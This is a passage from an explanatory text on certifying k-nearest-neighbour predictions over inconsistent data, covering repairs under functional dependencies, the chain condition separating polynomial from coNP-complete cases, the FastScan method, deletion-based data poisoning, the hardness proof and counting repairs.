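Each repair leaves out two records, so a budget of two deletions covers all four repairs. But the prediction from the six records is unstable under that budget, because deleting both t₁ and t₂ changes it to 2. No repair leaves out both, since t₁ conflicts with nothing once t₂ is deleted. Certainty over repairs therefore assumes that one record in each conflicting pair is right. If t₁ and t₂ are both wrong, the correct data are not among the repairs.

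Here a program could simply try every repair. With 50 conflicting pairs, there would be about 10¹⁵.

### Which dependencies make the problem hard

The main result uses three complexity classes. P contains the yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. coNP contains the yes-or-no problems in which every "no" answer has a proof that a program can check in polynomial time. #P contains the problems of counting solutions when a program can check each one in polynomial time.

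Deciding whether a prediction is certain is in coNP, because two repairs with different predictions prove that it is not certain. A problem is coNP-complete if it is in coNP and at least as hard as every other problem in coNP. A polynomial-time algorithm for a coNP-complete problem would show that P = NP.

Fan and Koutris prove that, for a given k, the difficulty of verifying a k-NN prediction depends on whether the left-hand sides of the dependencies form a chain, meaning that for any two of them, one includes the other.

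- If the dependencies are equivalent to a set whose left-hand sides form a chain, deciding certainty is in P.
- Otherwise it is coNP-complete, even for k = 1.

The traffic-camera rules form a chain, because "number plate, state" is part of "time, number plate, state". A typical set that doesn't form a chain is A → B and B → A, because neither A nor B includes the other. For example, each patient may have only one scan, and each scan may belong to only one patient.

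The word "equivalent" matters because a set of rules that isn't a chain may become one when a redundant rule is removed. Adding "department, number plate, state → make" to the traffic-camera rules breaks the chain, but the new rule already follows from the first one, so the set is still equivalent to a chain. Livshits and colleagues show that a program can check in polynomial time whether an equivalent chain exists.

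### The algorithm for chains

The algorithm runs k-NN on any one repair to get a label y. It then looks for a repair in which another label l gets at least as many votes as y, so a tie counts as a change of prediction.

For each rival label l, the algorithm goes through the records in order of distance. At each position τ, it considers the repairs that keep exactly k of the τ nearest records, since those k records are the voters. It finds the largest lead l can have over y in any of these repairs. If this lead is zero or more at any position, the prediction is not certain.

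To find the lead, the program breaks the data into smaller groups. For a group of records J, let M_i(J) be the largest lead of l over y among the τ nearest records, over all repairs of J that keep exactly i of those records. If no such repair exists, M_i(J) is minus infinity. The program needs M_k for the whole dataset and computes it by recursion:

1. If no dependencies remain, J has only one repair, which is J itself. The program counts its votes.
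2. If some dependency has an empty left-hand side, ∅ → B, all the records in a repair must share one value of B. The program splits J by the value of B, solves each group without B in the rules, and takes the largest result for each i.
3. If some attribute A is on the left of every dependency, records with different values of A never conflict. The program splits J by the value of A, removes A from the rules, solves each group and adds the results together.

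A chain guarantees that one of these cases always applies. Its smallest left-hand side is contained in all the others, so the program can split by the attributes in that side until it is empty, then use the second case. For the traffic cameras, the program splits by plate and state, chooses one make, then splits by time and chooses one department for each time.

The third case needs dynamic programming, because the program must decide how many of the i voters come from each group. It adds the groups one at a time and stores the best lead for each number of voters so far:

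best(g, j) = the maximum, over u from 0 to j, of best(g − 1, u) + M_{j−u}(group g).

In the six-record example, the five nearest records are all except t₄. The rival label is 2, and the four values of A define the groups.

| Group | Record kept | Voters | Lead of label 2 over label 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = 1 | t₁ or t₂ | 1 | −1 |
| A = 2 | t₃ | 1 | +1 |
| A = 2 | t₄ | 0 | 0 |
| A = 3 | t₅ | 1 | −1 |
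| A = 4 | t₆ | 1 | +1 |

Keeping t₃ would tie label 2 with label 0, but with four voters instead of three. To have exactly three voters, the repair must keep t₄, which leaves label 2 one vote behind. Label 2 is also one vote behind when τ = 4, and no other position allows exactly three voters. Label 1 never gets a vote, so the program confirms that label 0 is certain.

The same recursion works for weighted votes if each record has a fixed weight. The running time is polynomial in the number of records, but the exponent varies with the dependencies. Fan and Koutris say this may make the algorithm impractical when the exponent is not small.

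### A faster method for a single primary key

A primary key is an attribute, such as a patient number, that determines all the others. Records with the same key form a block, and a repair keeps exactly one record from each block. The candidate lists of Karlaš and colleagues are blocks whose records all have the same label. Unlike MinMax and SortScan, Fan and Koutris's faster method also works when records in a block have different labels.

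For each rival l, the method first prunes every block. It removes:

- any record labelled y if the block contains a farther record, since switching to the farther one never hurts l relative to y
- any record that is farther away than a record labelled l in the same block, since the nearer one is at least as good for l.

For instance, if the labels in a block are y, l, y in order of distance, only the l remains. If they are y, c, y, where c is a third label, the c and the second y remain. After pruning, each block has at most one record labelled y or l, and that record is the farthest in its block.

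The second step, FastScan, moves outwards through the remaining records. A block has started once the scan reaches its first record and finished once the scan reaches its last. Finished blocks must each supply a voter, while a block that has started but not finished can supply one or wait. A repair that overturns the prediction exists exactly when, at some position, both of these conditions hold:

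- The number of finished blocks is at most k, and the number of started blocks is at least k.
- The scan has passed at least as many records labelled l as forced votes for y. A vote for y is forced if that record is the only one left in its block.

Fan and Koutris illustrate this with k = 3 and 16 records in five blocks, marked by colour. In order of distance, the eight nearest records have the labels 1 1 1 3 1 1 3 1, and the other eight have the labels 2 1 3 3 1 1 3 3.

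A repair that keeps the first two records predicts label 1. To test label 3 as the rival, pruning reduces the sequence to

1 3 3 2 3 3.

Each of the first three records is now alone in its block, and the 2 shares a block with one of the last two 3s. FastScan proceeds as follows:

| Record reached | Blocks started | Blocks finished | Votes for 3 | Forced votes for 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (label 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
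| Second (label 3) | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Third (label 3) | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

At the third record, exactly three blocks have started and finished, and label 3 leads by two votes to one, so the prediction is not certain. Once the records are sorted by distance, the method takes time proportional to the number of records times the number of labels, whatever the value of k.

### Data poisoning in the same framework

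Fan and Koutris also cover possible worlds that do not come from conflicts. In one model, the user marks some records as suspect and assumes that at most m of them are bad. Each possible world leaves out at most m suspect records. If every record is suspect, these worlds are exactly the training sets in Δ_m(T), so the model includes data poisoning as defined by deletions.

The algorithm for this model is the same as the one that counts deletions for fixed k, except that it never removes a trusted record. At each step it removes a suspect voter labelled y if there is one, otherwise a suspect voter with a label other than y or l, and otherwise a suspect voter labelled l. Sorting takes most of the running time when there are few labels.

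Trusting a few records can make a prediction much harder to overturn. In the earlier example with k = 5 and labels A A B A A A B B A, three deletions overturn the prediction. If the user has checked the first, second and fourth records, those three As always vote, so A keeps its majority however many of the other records are bad.

In another model, each doubtful attribute has a finite list of possible values. A program can write out every combination of values for a record and give them all the same identifier, which acts as a primary key. A record with two doubtful attributes and five possible values for each becomes a block of 25 combinations.

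### How the hardness proof works

The proof starts with two attributes, A and B, that are both keys. Each value of A and each value of B is a point, and each record is a line between its two values. Two records conflict exactly when their lines share a point. A set of lines that share no points is called a matching, so the repairs are the maximal matchings.

In an example from Fan and Koutris's slides, the records are (1, 2), (1, 4) and (3, 4). The record (1, 4) conflicts with both others, so one repair keeps (1, 2) and (3, 4), and the other keeps only (1, 4).

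Suppose that k = 1 and that every record labelled 0 is closer to the input than every record labelled 1. A repair then gives the prediction 1 only if it contains no record labelled 0. Because a repair is maximal, it can leave out a record only if that record conflicts with one it keeps. Overturning the prediction therefore means finding records labelled 1 that do not conflict with one another, such that every record labelled 0 conflicts with at least one of them.

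This search can encode logical satisfiability. A formula such as "(p or q) and (not p or r)" is satisfiable if some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause in brackets true. The proof uses formulas in which each variable appears twice as itself and once negated. It translates them as follows:

- Each clause becomes a near record, so the repair must keep a far record that conflicts with it.
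- Each variable becomes a group of six far records and two near ones. Making the variable true frees far records that conflict with the clauses containing it. Making it false frees one that conflicts with the clause containing its negation.
- The two near records in the group prevent a repair from using the variable as both true and false.

A repair without near records exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable. There is always another repair that contains the nearest record and so predicts 0. The prediction is therefore certain exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable.

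For larger k, the proof adds k − 1 records that are close to the input and conflict with no other record. Their labels alternate between 0 and 1, so the kth neighbour decides the prediction. For other dependencies without a chain, the proof rewrites each record with the new attributes so that the same pairs conflict.

Aaronson (2026) reported that in October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that deciding the satisfiability of formulas with three literals per clause takes exponential time. The new algorithm takes roughly exp(n/√log n) steps. That still grows faster than any polynomial, so the coNP-completeness result stands, but one can no longer use the hypothesis to argue that checking certainty must take exponential time.

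### Why linked edits are harder than independent ones

Within a change budget, deleting one record never forces or forbids deleting another. With k fixed, a program can therefore pick the most damaging deletions one at a time, so counting votes is enough to verify stability.

The choices are also independent under a primary key, because the record kept in one block does not affect the other blocks. With a longer chain, the choices are nested. Choosing "Mazda" determines which traffic-camera records remain, but the program can then resolve the conflicts at each time separately.

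With two keys, keeping one record can force another into the repair even if the two have no value in common. Livshits and colleagues give four records, (0, 1), (0, 2), (1, 2) and (1, 3), in which each conflicts only with its neighbours in the list. Keeping the second rules out the third, and the fourth must then stay because nothing else conflicts with it. In a large table such effects can spread through many records, so a program can't divide the data into groups and solve each one separately. Livshits and colleagues prove that dependencies are equivalent to a chain exactly when no table can contain four records that conflict in this pattern.

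These links make it hard to verify the prediction for even a single test input, with only two attributes and k = 1. The earlier hardness result for one insertion relied on many test inputs and a growing number of features.

A user can still get a sound but incomplete check by ignoring the links. Every repair keeps all the records without conflicts, so the user can mark the conflicting records as suspect and allow enough deletions to cover every repair. If no allowed set of deletions changes the prediction, the prediction is certain. The check is inconclusive in the six-record example because it allows the deletion of both t₁ and t₂.

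The difficulty also depends on what is being computed. Suppose each record has a weight for how much the user trusts it. With two keys, a program can find the repair with the largest total weight in polynomial time, because this is a standard matching problem, but finding the repair with the smallest total weight is NP-hard. Making a prediction from the most trusted repair is therefore easy, but checking whether the other repairs give the same prediction can be hard.

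### Counting the repairs behind each label

When a prediction is not certain, a user may want to know how many repairs support each label. Fan and Koutris prove that the same condition separates the cases where counting is easy from those where it is hard. If the dependencies are equivalent to a chain, a program can count the repairs in polynomial time for a fixed number of labels. It uses the same recursion but adds repair counts instead of taking the largest lead. It must also track the lead over every rival at once, so the running time grows exponentially with the number of labels. Whether this growth is avoidable is an open question.

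Without a chain, the counting problem is #P-complete. The proof gives every record the same label, so every repair yields that prediction and the answer is the total number of repairs, which Livshits and colleagues had already shown is #P-complete to compute. Counting can therefore be hard even when the prediction is obviously certain.

Without a chain, even approximating the count is as hard as approximating the number of assignments that satisfy a logical formula.
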